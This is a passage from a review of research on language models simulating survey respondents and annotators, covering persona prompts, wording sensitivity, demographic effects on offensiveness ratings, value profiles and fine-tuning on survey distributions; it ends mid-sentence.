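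### Contested questions and relevant attributes

Fröhling and colleagues compared whole distributions instead, and asked whether the amount of disagreement among people explains when personas help. For questions with ordered options, they measured disagreement as

D = −Σ_k p_k log₂(1 − |k − μ| / d),

where p_k is the share of people choosing option k, μ is the average answer and d is the distance between the ends of the scale. D is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if half the population is at each end. The 2024 answers to the income question score about 0.60. For questions with unordered options, they used entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1 in the same way.

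Fröhling and colleagues used four surveys, two from the United States and two from Germany. From each, they chose the ten questions with the most disagreement and the ten with the least. The 2024 General Social Survey question about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong has a disagreement score of 0.89, while the World Values Survey question about the importance of family has a score of 0.14 among Americans. They then had six open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answer as each respondent, using a persona with five attributes. They measured error as the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

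On average, personas brought the distributions of the models' answers closer to people's, and they worked better on contested questions than on questions with broad agreement. Without personas, the models did better where people agreed. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that a model's default answer tends to be the majority view. If nearly everyone holds that view, a persona can only move the model's answer away from it, but if people are divided, the model needs information about them to predict who will answer differently.

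The pattern was weaker in the German surveys and had exceptions. On the German General Social Survey, Llama models did better without personas on the contested questions, and Qwen models did better with personas on the uncontested ones under three of the six ways of choosing attributes.

Part of the gain could also come just from more varied answers, which improve the match on contested questions but worsen it where most people agree. A good check would be to shuffle the attributes among respondents and see whether the gain disappears on questions where those attributes matter.

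The comparison of attributes provides some evidence that personas did more than spread out the answers. The best method used the five survey variables most strongly correlated with the target question. Another method used the same five variables for every target question, chosen because respondents differed most on them. Those personas varied widely but contained less relevant information, and they did worse. Asking the language model to pick the attributes, or to score each one for importance, also did worse than using correlations. The models' picks also varied between runs, and the most frequent pick appeared in only about 15 percent of runs for the smallest models, compared with 57 percent for Llama-3.3-70B.

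So researchers should use survey data to choose persona attributes, but this requires people's answers to the target question or a similar one. With those answers, researchers could also train an ordinary statistical model to predict responses. Fröhling and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to identify important attributes, but did not report how well the forests predicted the answers. They cite earlier work in which persona prompts were competitive with random forests in most settings.

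### Values instead of demographics

Demographic attributes predict opinions partly because they are associated with values, so a persona might work better if it described the values directly. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, using ten World Values Survey items. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use these items to place societies on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. A language model wrote a sentence beginning with "You" for each possible answer to each item, and each persona combined the sentences that matched one real respondent's answers.

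Abels and colleagues tested 12 models on 35 other questions from the same survey, for ten countries. They compared value personas with demographic personas and with two simpler prompts, one asking the model to answer as a typical human and the other as a typical person from the country. The table shows the average difference between the simulated and real national averages, as a fraction of the length of the answer scale.

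| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Typical person from the country | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.170 |
| Demographic persona | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| Value persona | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

On a scale from 1 to 10, these averages equal errors of about 1.5 points for the typical human and 1.0 for value personas. Value personas had a lower average error than demographic ones in all 12 models, although the difference was smaller for GPT-5.4 (0.098 versus 0.116) than for most others. Value personas helped most in countries where the models started out furthest from the real answers. Naming the country was less reliable and made the answers for Iceland considerably worse.

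The wording of the value sentences mattered because models infer too much from a single opinion. Abels and colleagues therefore instructed the model that wrote the sentences to avoid implying broader views, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality, for example, would not suggest that the person is conservative about everything. Sentences written without this instruction led to larger errors. Full sentences also worked better than listing the respondent's original answers as examples.

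This is good evidence that values are more useful than demographics for predicting national averages. But the value personas contain real people's answers on subjects closely related to some of the test questions. For instance, attitudes to homosexuality strongly predict attitudes to divorce. Abels and colleagues did not compare their method with a statistical model that used the same ten answers, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed.

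The simulated answers were still too similar to one another. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also shifts the average toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 80, 19 and 1 percent to options 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 1.21. At a temperature of 2, these become about 63, 30 and 7 percent, and the average rises to 1.44. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction:

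q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) exp(β r_k),

where r_k is the number of the option and β is whatever value keeps the average unchanged. In the example, this gives about 81, 17 and 2 percent, which is slightly more spread out than the original with the same average. They chose the temperature for each question using human answers to all the other questions, and the corrected distributions matched people's much more closely. This adjustment makes the spread more realistic, but it adds no information about which people hold which view.

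### Personas inferred from behavior

Companies often know what people have bought or reviewed but not what they think about public issues. Lee and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the records of real people, including film reviews from 1,079 people and Amazon purchases from 5,027. The model wrote a persona for each person, which included guesses at 11 demographic attributes and its confidence in each guess. To simulate a group such as Democrats, the researchers used the 30 personas that the model had most confidently placed in that group.

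They compared these personas with ones that Claude invented without any records, and with prompts that contained no description, only the country, or only the attribute that defined the group. The target surveys were the General Social Survey, two Pew surveys and two sets of questions from SocSci210, a collection of social science studies. The table shows the total variation distance between the answers in each condition and those of real demographic groups.

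| Prompt | General Social Survey | Pew, guns | Pew, gender | SocSci210, gender | SocSci210, inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.311 | 0.241 |
| Country only | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.204 |
| One attribute | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.323 | 0.204 |
| Invented personas | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.157 | 0.330 | 0.191 |
| Film reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.315 | 0.203 |
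| Purchases | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.309 | 0.208 |

The personas based on film reviews beat the prompt with no description on only one of the five surveys. Those based on purchases did somewhat better, but they beat the single-attribute prompt ("You are male") only once.

One reason is that tastes in films may not predict attitudes to guns well. Another is that the model often guessed people's demographics wrong and put personas in the wrong groups. Lee and colleagues checked the second explanation with personas built from other surveys, where they knew the respondents' true demographics. Assigning personas from the Pew gender survey to the correct groups reduced the error on the General Social Survey from 0.184 to 0.159. On the gun survey, the error fell from 0.195 to 0.172, just below the 0.178 for a single attribute.

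Personas built from answers to the same survey did better still, but only when they used most of the questions and the respondents' true demographics. Lee and colleagues split 60 General Social Survey questions between building personas and testing them. With 80 percent of the questions used for building and the true demographics included, the error was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for a single attribute, and the personas had the lower error in all three random splits of the questions. With 20 to 60 percent of the questions, the two methods were about equal. Without the true demographics, even personas built from 80 percent of the questions had an error of 0.163 and did worse than a single attribute in all three splits, perhaps because some personas again ended up in the wrong groups.

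Lee and colleagues argue that behavioral personas are still worth having because researchers can trace each simulated answer to a particular description. This helps explain why a simulation produced an odd result, but a persona can offer a plausible explanation for an answer and still be wrong about the group.

### Sensitivity to wording

People's answers also depend on how a survey words and orders its questions, but simulated answers can change with parts of the prompt that no human respondent would see, such as the instruction to adopt the persona. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes systematic differences in how personas answer prompts that have the same meaning. Because the differences are systematic, adding more personas does not average them out. A company that uses one prompt to test two advertisements on 10,000 simulated customers could measure the difference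 between them very precisely, even though another wording of the prompt would reverse the result.

The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. Abels and colleagues tried more than a dozen instructions, including "answer the survey as yourself" and "predict how a realistic adult would answer", and found only modest differences in accuracy. But a prompt tuned for one purpose may be a poor choice for another, since some of Huang and Lee's changes improved agreement with individuals while worsening the overall distribution.

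The order of questions can matter too. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had 1,141 personas answer 36 questions about media use, first in the questionnaire's order and then in a different random order for each persona. The average error fell from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points with the random orders, but every bias kept its direction. The personas still overstated the use of generative AI and subscription services and understated the use of short videos and streaming.

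Researchers can detect some inconsistencies without human data. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) asked models to rate how harmful various claims were to specific groups, answering as men, as women and as the average person. If men give an average rating of 2 and women give 4, the average for everyone should fall between the two. The researchers tested four ways of asking for the average person's view on four divisive topics. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and wording met this condition for at least 80 percent of claims. For GPT-4.1, only one of the four wordings met it for even 70 percent of claims, and only on illegal immigration.

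This check is easy to fail when a model gives men and women nearly identical ratings. GPT-5-mini's simulated men and women differed by only 0.10 points on claims about abortion, so a small random shift could put the average outside the range. Still, prompts that should describe the same population can clearly produce different simulated populations, and a researcher who used only one prompt would not notice.

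Researchers can vary the prompt so that one wording doesn't determine the whole result. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) randomly assigns each simulated respondent one of three instructions and one of three styles of description, with the attributes in random order, and keeps that prompt for all 100 questions. Some of the differences between respondents then come from their prompts, so the extra variety is not all human-like. If researchers instead pick the wording that best matches a set of real answers, Huang and Lee recommend testing it on different answers, because otherwise they will overestimate its accuracy.

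### When a persona prompt is worth using

Persona prompts work on almost any model and can produce a group estimate cheaply, from a few dozen calls per question. Abels and colleagues found that most of the benefit of value personas came from a small number of them. This makes the method attractive for roughly estimating how average answers would differ between countries, or for extending an existing survey to a few questions it didn't include.

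But the better personas relied on data that had to be collected from real people, namely respondents' own values, dozens of their earlier answers or correlations from a previous survey. Without such data, a single attribute can do as well as a long description, and Jang and colleagues found, as did Doudkin, that asking the model directly for the population's percentages was more accurate than polling personas. Simulating small groups is particularly risky because the results are the hardest to check against human answers, and researchers often most want to simulate these groups because they are difficult to survey.

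Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend always reporting the results of the same prompt without a persona, which takes little extra work. If a claim is about a subgroup, the comparison should cover that subgroup separately, because a persona can improve the average while making some groups' answers worse.

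## Can a model predict how different people will rate the same text?

A survey typically asks thousands of people a few dozen questions. In a rating dataset, several people label each of hundreds or thousands of texts, and each person labels many of them. Researchers can therefore measure disagreement about each text and separate people's general reaction to it from a particular rater's. They can also hold back some texts to test predictions for raters whose other labels the model has seen, or hold back some raters to test predictions for new people.

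Ratings are a sharper test than survey answers, but only if we measure how much information about the rater improves on a prediction from the text alone. Nearly everyone finds a threat more offensive than a recipe, so a model can get many labels right without any information about the raters. Demographic descriptions improve predictions for individual raters very little, and examples of a rater's earlier judgments improve them more.

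### How much disagreement demographics explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much a rater's attributes could help predict their ratings. For each of ten rating datasets, they fitted a regression that predicted ratings from each text's average, adjusted for the rater's attributes. These attributes were mostly demographic, but some datasets also recorded attitudes or habits. The attributes explained less than 10 percent of the variance in ratings in nine datasets and 10.6 percent in the tenth, while differences between texts explained up to about 70 percent. For comparison, the same kinds of attributes explained 72 percent of the variance in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election.

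These percentages somewhat understate the role of attributes in disagreement, because the total variance includes differences between texts, which a rater's attributes can't explain. The last column below gives the attributes' share of the variance that remains after removing those differences. For offensiveness, that is 2.9 / (100 − 29.0), or 4.1 percent.

| Ratings | Explained by the text (%) | Explained by attributes (%) | Attributes' share of the rest (%) |
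|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 44.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 29.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 29.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Irony | 19.8 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Toxicity | 24.3 | 10.6 | 14.0 |
| Social acceptability | 33.5 | 9.7 | 14.6 |

Across all ten datasets, this share runs from about 1 to 15 percent. The true share may be higher, because the regressions ignored combinations of attributes and assumed that each attribute has the same effect on every text. For example, Catholics might rate a joke about nuns differently from everyone else even if they rate most texts like other people do. Still, most of the disagreement must come from something other than the attributes in these datasets.

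Hu and Collier also had six language models predict individual ratings in four of the datasets, with and without the rater's attributes in the prompt. The gains were small and uneven. GPT-4, the most accurate model, did slightly worse with the attributes on three datasets and better on irony. The attributes helped most with texts where raters disagreed often but only slightly. But on survey questions, persona prompts worked better the more strongly the attributes correlated with people's answers. A 70-billion-parameter model captured 81 percent of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. So models can use demographic information when it predicts the answer, but it predicts very little in most rating tasks.

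*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) supports this with newer data. It used DICES, D3CODE and the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, and looked only at how people's ratings of the same text varied. No single attribute explained more than 6.2 percent of this variation in D3CODE, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN or 1.7 percent in DICES. Two raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 percent.

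### A rating in three parts

Wang and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of a shared baseline, a demographic shift and a personal residual:

y_ij = c(x_i) + δ(x_i, z_j) + ε_ij.

Here y_ij is 1 if rater j finds text i offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline c(x_i) is the share of a broad population that would find the text offensive. The shift δ(x_i, z_j) is how far people with rater j's demographic profile, z_j, differ on average from that baseline on this text. The residual ε_ij is the remainder, which averages zero among people with the same profile.

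Suppose 40 percent of all people and 55 percent of Canadians would find a joke about Canada offensive. The rating breaks down as 1 = 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.45 for a Canadian who finds it offensive, and as 0 = 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.55 for one who doesn't. Even a perfect demographic model gives 0.55 for both people, so it can't distinguish between them.

The residuals matter less when the goal is to predict an average. Suppose a researcher compares the average prediction for n raters with the average of their real ratings. If the residuals are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The expected squared error is therefore

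error = (squared error in the average predicted baseline and shift) + σ²/n.

Demographic information can reduce only the first term. Suppose it cuts that term from 0.02 to 0.01, and σ² is 0.20. For a single rater, the total error falls from 0.22 to 0.21, or about 5 percent, which would be hard to detect. With nine raters per text, about the number in POPQUORN, the total error falls by 24 percent. With 81, the average in DICES, it falls by 45 percent. The demographic information removes the same 0.01 of error in all three cases, but this is a larger share of the total when more raters are averaged because there is less noise.

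Wang and colleagues prompted nine models and fine-tuned four smaller ones. Each model predicted whether a given rater would find a text offensive and estimated what share of a broad population would. The researchers compared a prompt without demographics, one with the rater's profile, and one that also asked the model to reason about how people with that profile would read the text. The table shows the average results. Accuracy gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive ratings, so random guessing would score 0.5. The other two columns give the mean squared error in the predicted share of raters who found a text offensive.

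| Models and prompt | Accuracy for individuals | Error for groups | Error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no demographics | 0.587 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Prompted, profile | 0.589 | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Prompted, profile and reasoning | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, no demographics | 0.583 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Fine-tuned, profile | 0.580 | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Fine-tuned, profile and reasoning | 0.565 | 0.181 | 0.075 |

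As the formula predicts, the profile barely changed the error for individuals, reduced it for groups, and reduced it most for the population. Wang and colleagues conclude that studies of individual raters underestimate the value of demographic information.

But much of this gain can be explained simply by profiles making the model's answers vary. Without a profile, a model receives the same input for every rater of a text. The fine-tuned models always gave their most likely answer, so they predicted the same "yes" or "no" for everyone, and the predicted share of "yes" answers could only be 0 or 1. With profiles, the input varies between raters, so the answers can vary too, and the predicted share can fall between 0 and 1. As with survey answers, almost any added variety reduces the error when people are divided.

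Other results in the same study suggest that this effect is large. Wang and colleagues also trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to classify the texts. When they averaged its yes-or-no predictions, adding a demographic description of the rater reduced the population error from 0.120 to 0.088. But BERT also produces probabilities, which can reflect disagreement without a description. Their error was 0.029 without the description and 0.030 with it, so the description helped only when the output could not otherwise reflect disagreement. The probabilities were more accurate than the population estimates of any of the larger language models in the study, with or without demographics.

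Demographic shifts are more likely to improve predictions for particular groups than for the whole population, where they largely cancel out. The group results have the same problem as the population results, though, because a model without profiles also predicts the same answer for everyone in a group. Shuffling the profiles among raters would be a good check here too.

Comparing the models' own estimates of the population share is fairer, because a model can give any share with or without a profile. For single estimates by the prompted models, the mean squared error was 0.067 without demographics, 0.061 with a profile and 0.059 with reasoning. These differences are not statistically significant, although some other measures of error improved significantly. The improvement may be partly because models without profiles overestimate agreement. For 37 percent of the texts, they predicted that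 fewer than 10 percent of people would find the text offensive. With a profile, they predicted this for 27 percent of the texts. It was actually true of 17 percent.

### Reasoning about the audience

Models given a profile but not told to reason about it usually predicted no demographic shift. In the reasoning version, the model first wrote one to three sentences about whether the rater's group would read this particular text differently. It then predicted a shift of −1 (less offensive), 0 (no different) or +1 (more offensive).

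In one example from D3CODE, 43 percent of raters found a post about Canadians offensive, including one Canadian rater. A fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to estimate that percentage and predict the Canadian rater's answer. Without demographics, it estimated 10 percent and wrongly predicted that the rater would not find the post offensive. With the rater's profile, it estimated 30 percent, but it predicted that the profile would not shift the rater's answer and still got that answer wrong. When it also used reasoning, it estimated 40 percent, predicted that a Canadian would be more sensitive to the post, and got the rater's answer right.

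Reasoning also helped models predict which groups tend to find texts more or less offensive. The models were much worse at predicting exceptions, such as a text that offends a group whose members usually rate texts as harmless. Only the prompted models with reasoning did significantly better than chance at this, and by less than 4 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then changed the models' intermediate estimates on POPQUORN to see how much the final predictions depended on them. One of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, had an F1 score of 0.458 with reasoning (F1 combines the share of predicted offensive ratings that were correct with the share of actual offensive ratings the model found). Replacing its population estimate with the true share raised the score to 0.549, and replacing it with the estimate for a random other text lowered it to 0.432, as expected if this baseline matters. But replacing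 the model's shift with the shift for a random other text raised the score to 0.500, so at least for this model and dataset, matching the shift to the text made the predictions worse.

Asking for reasoning does make a model's assumptions easier to inspect. In the example about Canadians, the model also assumed that women are more sensitive to some kinds of offensive language. A researcher can notice and question that assumption, but couldn't if the model gave only a rating.

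### Familiar raters and new raters

Perhaps models need training to learn how demographics relate to ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. Their DEMO dataset contains 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 raters, across five tasks (intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict a rater's label from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds so they could detect small differences between versions.

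When the test contained new texts but raters seen in training, adding demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the rater's ID improved them much more, and adding demographics on top of the ID made no substantial difference. An ID such as "72" contains no information about a person, but during training the model can learn, for example, that rater 72 seldom uses the top of the scale.

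When the test contained new raters, neither demographics nor IDs helped noticeably. This is unsurprising for IDs, since the model had never seen the new raters' IDs. But if women in their sixties tend to find certain emails rude, a model that has learned this from some of them should be able to apply it to others.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographic profiles to identify individual raters. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters are white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one is an Asian man aged 30 to 34 with a college degree, so his profile identifies him. The researchers therefore compared raters with unique profiles to those with the most common ones. Including demographics greatly improved predictions for the unique profiles but didn't consistently improve them for the common ones. The researchers acknowledge that people with rare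 profiles might also have unusual experiences that affect their ratings more. Either way, the model learned mostly about particular people and very little that applied to others.

There may still be demographic patterns to learn. For the test on new raters, the offensiveness model was trained on more than 9,000 ratings, but they came from only 183 people, a small sample for finding effects that explain a few percent of the disagreement. The sentiment model had 1,036 training raters and did no better, but everyone in that dataset was over 50, so it could learn little about age.

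Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results by building demographic groups into their model's design. Their network, described in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, has several small subnetworks and selects two or three for each rating based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. On a toxicity dataset with 17,172 raters, it had a lower error in every demographic group than all the competing models, including a version of the fine-tuned Llama that Orlikowski and colleagues used. It also did well on two smaller datasets with a lot of disagreement.

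However, this network also learns a separate representation of each rater, and many raters appear in both the training and the test data. The overlap is 40 percent for the toxicity dataset and 85 to 92 percent for the other four. Some of the network's advantage could therefore come from recognizing individuals. When Wang and colleagues trained the same design on their three datasets, its accuracy for individual raters was 0.505, or about chance. They used different data and yes-or-no labels, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that the design doesn't work on every dataset. The toxicity result is the best reason to think models could learn real demographic patterns from a large enough pool of raters.

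Learning about individuals is useful when the same people will rate more texts. In the tests on familiar raters, models with IDs came closer to the real distribution of ratings on the texts that divided people most. This could help a company with a fixed team of raters predict which new texts they will disagree about, but it doesn't help simulate people who have never rated anything.

### Whose ratings a model matches

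Models given no profile also match some groups' ratings better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, using the similarity score based on earth mover's distance. Every model matched college-educated raters better than raters with more or less education. All base models and most instruction-tuned ones also matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.089 is like moving 36 percent of the answers one step further from the real ones. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01.

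Part of the racial gap is an artifact of having fewer Black raters per text, which makes their rating distributions less smooth and harder to match. When the researchers compared equal numbers of raters, the gap shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the tuned models and most base models.

A profile should correct this default by moving a model's ratings toward those of the group it names. Among the instruction-tuned models, however, profiles had almost no effect on average, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Asking a tuned model to answer as a White person, a man or someone with a college degree improved the match with that group, while asking it to answer as a Black person, an Asian person or a woman worsened it. The losses were greatest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters, by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and by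 0.087 for Black women.

The next table helps explain why. It uses a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive). The first row shows how far each group's average rating was from the average of all raters. The other two rows show how much the group's profile changed the models' average rating.

| | White | Black | Asian | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | −0.018 | +0.052 | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
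| Change in base models | −0.070 | +0.005 | −0.031 | −0.044 | −0.026 |
| Change in tuned models | −0.026 | +0.080 | +0.010 | −0.004 | +0.039 |

Black raters rated the comments 0.070 more offensive than White raters did. Switching the profile from White to Black raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.106, about one and a half times the real difference. Men and women gave almost identical ratings, but switching the profile from a man to a woman raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.043. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles trigger stereotypes about who takes offense. The gender result is especially good evidence for this, because there was almost no real difference to exaggerate.

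Profiles can also improve a model's score without capturing anything about the group. Without a profile, the models' average politeness rating was 0.38, while people's was 0.58. Most profiles raised the models' ratings and so improved the match, but only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction that the group differed from other raters. A simple correction for the models' generally low ratings might have worked just as well.

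Adding a profile improved the average match for 10 of 11 base models, but for only 5 of 12 tuned ones. In the table, the difference between Black and White profiles is 0.075 for base models, close to the real difference of 0.070. Sorensen (2025) also found, in the doctoral dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, that instruction tuning makes models harder to steer toward particular people's judgments.

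But a tuned model with no profile usually matched a group better than a base model that had the group's profile, so base models aren't the better choice for simulating raters. Without profiles, the tuned models' similarity scores were 0.077 higher on average than the base models', and profiles raised the base models' scores by only 0.014. The base models rated comments as too offensive and most profiles lowered their ratings, so some of their improvement was a general correction. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

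These findings seem to conflict with the gains Wang and colleagues report for groups, but the two studies made different comparisons. Occhipinti and colleagues read the probability of every option, so their models could express disagreement without a profile, and adding a profile could improve the score only by changing the probabilities in the right way. In Wang and colleagues' study, part of the improvement probably came from replacing identical answers with varied ones. Their results were also averaged over all groups, which can hide losses for some groups. Occhipinti and colleagues also had the models answer immediately, while Wang and colleagues found that models predicted useful shifts only after reasoning about the audience.

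The studies consistently show that demographics are weak predictors of an individual rater's judgments, and that models can partly predict which groups find more texts offensive. It is unclear whether reasoning also helps models predict the size of these differences, since the shifts it produces indicate only a direction. Until this is checked separately for each group, it would be risky to use a demographic profile to represent minority raters, even with reasoning. For offensiveness ratings, leaving out the profile would have represented Black women better than including it.

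### Learning from a rater's past judgments

A few of a person's earlier ratings can reveal more than their demographics, for example that they tolerate swearing but not insults about religion. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a rater's judgments and write a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, fine-tuned on other people's ratings, then used the profile to predict the rater's remaining judgments.

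They measured how much a description reveals by how much it reduces the model's loss. The loss on one rating is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual answer. If L₀ is the average loss without any information about the rater, the share of useful information that a value profile keeps is

(L₀ − L_profile) / (L₀ − L_examples),

where L_examples is the loss when the model sees the original ratings instead of the summary. For instance, if the loss is 0.90 without information, 0.80 with the ratings and 0.83 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.07 / 0.10, or 70 percent.

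On the four largest datasets, value profiles kept more than 70 percent of the information. The "raters" in one of these datasets are abstract values, so only the other three are evidence about people. Value profiles also predicted ratings better than a full set of demographics in every dataset with demographic information except OpinionQA, where the questions are often political and the demographics include political affiliation. Combining value profiles with demographics generally worked best.

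All the test raters were new to the model, so these gains can't come from recognizing people, as they could for the familiar raters in the DEMO experiments. The model had a sample of each new person's judgments and had learned from other people how such samples relate to later ratings. Demographics alone didn't provide enough information for such gains.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters into clusters, with one value profile per cluster. On DICES, two clusters kept 60 percent of the useful information, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each rater. The two clusters differed mainly in how easily their members found a conversation toxic. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups, so no demographic persona could have separated them. But on OpinionQA, the clusters largely divided liberals from conservatives, even though the model that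 wrote the profiles had no demographic information. This supports the idea that demographics are useful when they correlate with what people disagree about.

Value profiles are easier to read and edit than a list of past ratings, and changing them affects the model's predictions in understandable ways. When asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the model gave "immoral" a probability of 94 percent with a profile that emphasized the collective good, and "moral" a probability of 92 percent with one that emphasized individual liberty. A profile is still a guess, because several sets of values could explain the same ratings. People also may not want a company to infer their values from their work. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles.

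Value profiles are also not yet good at predicting which texts will divide people. Sorensen and colleagues simulated 100 raters per text and compared the predicted agreement with the real agreement. The predictions explained less than 20 percent of the variation in agreement between texts, partly because the human data was noisy, with only about five real raters for most texts.

Researchers can also record how people reach their decisions. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained raters compare pairs of chatbot replies and choose the more helpful or less harmful one, or "neutral". Software logged what the raters opened and for how long. Afterward, the raters watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers gave four language models between one and eight examples of a person's judgments and had them predict that person's other choices.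 The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Information about the rater | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Judgments | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Judgments and software logs | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Judgments and spoken reasoning | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Judgments, logs and reasoning | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Spoken reasoning improved the predictions, while software logs made them worse. He and colleagues suggest that explanations state a person's criteria in words a model can use, while clicks and reading times are only indirectly related to those criteria. Summaries of the logs, such as how often someone reread a reply, might work better than the raw events. The best setup for harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and their explanations, got 58.1 percent right, 9.9 percentage points more than the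 same model without examples.

Some of this gain comes from information about the particular person. Replacing the rater's own examples with another rater's reduced average accuracy by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 points for helpfulness. But the simulations were not reliably more accurate than always predicting the rater's most common choice, which works fairly well for someone who chooses "neutral" most of the time.

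The simulations were also poor at predicting dissent. On the roughly one in five items where a rater disagreed with the majority, the simulations matched the rater's choice 37 percent of the time for harmlessness and 36 percent for helpfulness. He and colleagues note that random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time on these items, while predicting the majority choice would always be wrong.

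Collecting the explanations took about five times as long per item as collecting the logs, and people's explanations of their decisions may be partly rationalizations. He and colleagues also didn't ask the raters to judge the same pairs again later, so it is unclear how much more accurate predictions could get. The hardest raters to simulate were those who often disagreed with the majority and, for helpfulness, those who often chose "neutral". A panel of simulated raters would therefore tend to lose dissenting and undecided views first.

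## What does fine-tuning on human answers add, and how many answers does it need?

A persona prompt can only draw on what a model already associates with a group. Fine-tuning can change those associations, and on survey questions it usually brings response distributions closer to people's than prompting does. A few thousand human answers can be enough to correct the overall spread of a small model's answers, but learning how groups differ takes much more data. With only about a thousand answers and a need for one accurate estimate, it may be better to use most of them to correct the simulation's estimate than to train the model.

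### Three kinds of training data

A group's own writing is the easiest training data to collect in bulk. OpinionGPT uses it, and so does Modular Pluralism, a method that Suh and colleagues tested against their own. In Modular Pluralism, six copies of a model, each trained on text from a different community, comment on a survey question. Another model picks the comment that best fits the target group and answers with that comment in its prompt. This method got a group's most popular answer wrong 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for ordinary prompting. But its average earth mover's distance from the groups' real distributions was 0.285, far worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess. This is only weak evidence against using a group's writing, because the model that gives the final answer is instruction-tuned and tends to put nearly all its probability on one option. Still,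 people who post online are a skewed sample of their group, and their posts don't show what share of the group holds each view.

Group-level response distributions do show this. They don't require individual records, and published survey tables often contain them. But they don't show how one person's answers to different questions are related.

The third kind of data is individuals' answers, like the ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues trained on. Researchers need the raw survey files to use this data, but they can then combine many attributes in each person's description and contrast people who answered the same question differently.

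Most of the studies below train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the whole model. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers to train. The adapter is a small separate file that researchers can remove or swap for another.

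### SubPOP and its loss

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions. For the training set, they calculated how each of 22 groups had answered 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, which gave about 70,000 pairs of a group and a response distribution. Each group is defined by a single attribute, such as living in the South, being Hindu or earning less than $30,000. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey and are used only for testing. A second test, OpinionQA, uses questions from American Trends Panel polls that are not in the training data.

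Each training prompt states the group's attribute and asks the survey question. The loss compares the group's real distribution, p, with the model's probabilities for the option letters, q. It is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

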